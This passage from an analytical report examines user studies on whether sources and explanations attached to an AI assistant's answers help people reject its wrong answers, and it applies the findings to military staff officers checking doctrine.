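| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When there was no explanation, sources raised participants' agreement with Theta's right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with its wrong ones by 10. The effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002). Explanations raised agreement with both.

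The evidence is clearer for the 10-point drop on wrong answers than for the 6-point rise on right ones. A rough calculation from the number of participants gives 95% confidence intervals of about 3 to 17 points for the drop and −1 to 13 points for the rise.

The last two rows most closely resemble a military assistant, which would normally explain its answer. Adding sources to an explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers by 6 points, though the interval just includes zero, and hardly changed agreement with right ones. Participants still adopted 77% of the wrong answers that came with an explanation and three good sources.

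The benefit of sources would also look smaller with a better assistant, because there would be fewer wrong answers to catch. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and participants had behaved as they did in the experiment, they would have answered 72% of the questions correctly with an explanation alone and 74% with an explanation and sources. Somebody who always agreed with Theta would have scored 90%. In practice, people would probably learn to trust a more accurate assistant more.

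People may accept errors less readily than the study suggests, because its questions were difficult. When Theta gave no support for its answer, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, presumably because the wrong answers sounded more plausible. An officer may likewise find a wrong answer more plausible when a rule has changed, because the old version is more familiar.

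### What participants gained by opening a source

Participants who opened a source took about twice as long over the question, 2.1 minutes against 1.1, and were right more often.

| | Right when Theta was right | Right when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opened at least one source | 81.7% | 37.0% |
| Had sources but opened none | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| Had no sources | 72.7% | 19.5% |

As in Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants chose whether to check, so these figures don't show how much opening a source helped. But 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with a source, so some of the improvement very likely came from reading the sources.

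Participants were no more likely to open sources when Theta's answer was wrong than when it was right. Without an explanation, they opened sources for 28% of both right and wrong answers. With an explanation, they opened them for 25% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. They seem to have clicked out of habit or curiosity rather than because they had spotted a problem.

Participants adopted about 73% of the wrong answers that came with sources, and those who opened a source still kept 63%. A rule requiring everyone to open a source might therefore help less than expected. If everyone did as well as the participants who chose to open one, the overall rate would fall by about 10 percentage points. People who click only because a rule tells them to may read less carefully, so the real improvement could be smaller.

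In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. One participant used it to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. The participant accepted its answer at first, but then checked the sources, noticed the mistake and corrected it. A staff officer could catch a wrong planning factor in the same way if the source gave the right one.

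Readers can spot some errors without opening a source. Three of the 12 explanations for Theta's wrong answers were self-contradictory. In one, the claim that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's people was followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory answers and 83% of the other explained wrong answers. Reading the answer closely may protect a hurried officer from errors about as well as a list of links does.

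### Why bad links can raise trust while good ones reduce errors

Ding and colleagues found some sign that random citations raise trust, and Li and Aral found no clear penalty for invalid links. Both results can be consistent with Kim and colleagues', partly because ratings and decisions can move in opposite directions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised participants' rating of how well it justified the answer from 2.8 to 3.9 on a 7-point scale, but agreement with the answer fell by 10 points. Researchers who collected only the ratings would have concluded that sources made wrong answers more convincing.

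Participants also became more confident in their own final answers when Theta's wrong answer came with sources. This result is harder to interpret because some of them had used the sources to reject Theta's answer and were right to be confident.

How often people check matters too. Suppose that a link makes people who don't open it a little more likely to adopt a wrong answer, by u percentage points, and makes people who do open it less likely, by d points. If a share k of users open it, the link reduces errors overall only when

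k × d > (1 − k) × u

If links raised adoption of wrong answers by 5 points among people who don't open them (an invented value for u), their net effect would depend on how many people do open them. At the 26% opening rate in Kim and colleagues' experiment, opening a source would have to lower adoption by more than about 14 points for links to do more good than harm. At a 12% rate, the threshold is about 37 points. At Pew's 1%, it is 495 points, which is impossible, so links would do more harm than good however much they helped the few people who opened them. But u may be close to zero when people have a question to answer, because participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment who opened nothing were no more likely to adopt a wrong answer than those without sources. It could be larger for a commander who glances at a slide.

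Staff officers have less time to check sources than people rating trivia, but a much better reason to, because soldiers will act on the order. None of these studies put participants under a deadline or had them look for a paragraph in a manual of several hundred pages, so officers could check at a higher or lower rate than any in the table.

For doctrine, the most important difference between these studies is the quality of the sources. Kim and colleagues found that their links were all real and relevant and tended to be accurate, so a participant who opened one had a good chance of finding the right answer, even when Theta was wrong. Ding and colleagues' links were random, so opening them didn't help participants find the answer, and opening Li and Aral's broken links could show only that a link was bad. In the think-aloud study, one participant became less confident after some links failed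 to open or contained nothing relevant.

Kim and colleagues could also pair a wrong answer with good sources because they produced the answers with ChatGPT and the links separately with Perplexity. An assistant that writes its answer from retrieved passages can make that kind of mistake by misreading a good source, and opening the source would then help. But if the assistant accurately summarizes a superseded manual, an officer who opens the manual will see that it matches the answer and have more reason than before to put the old rule into the order.
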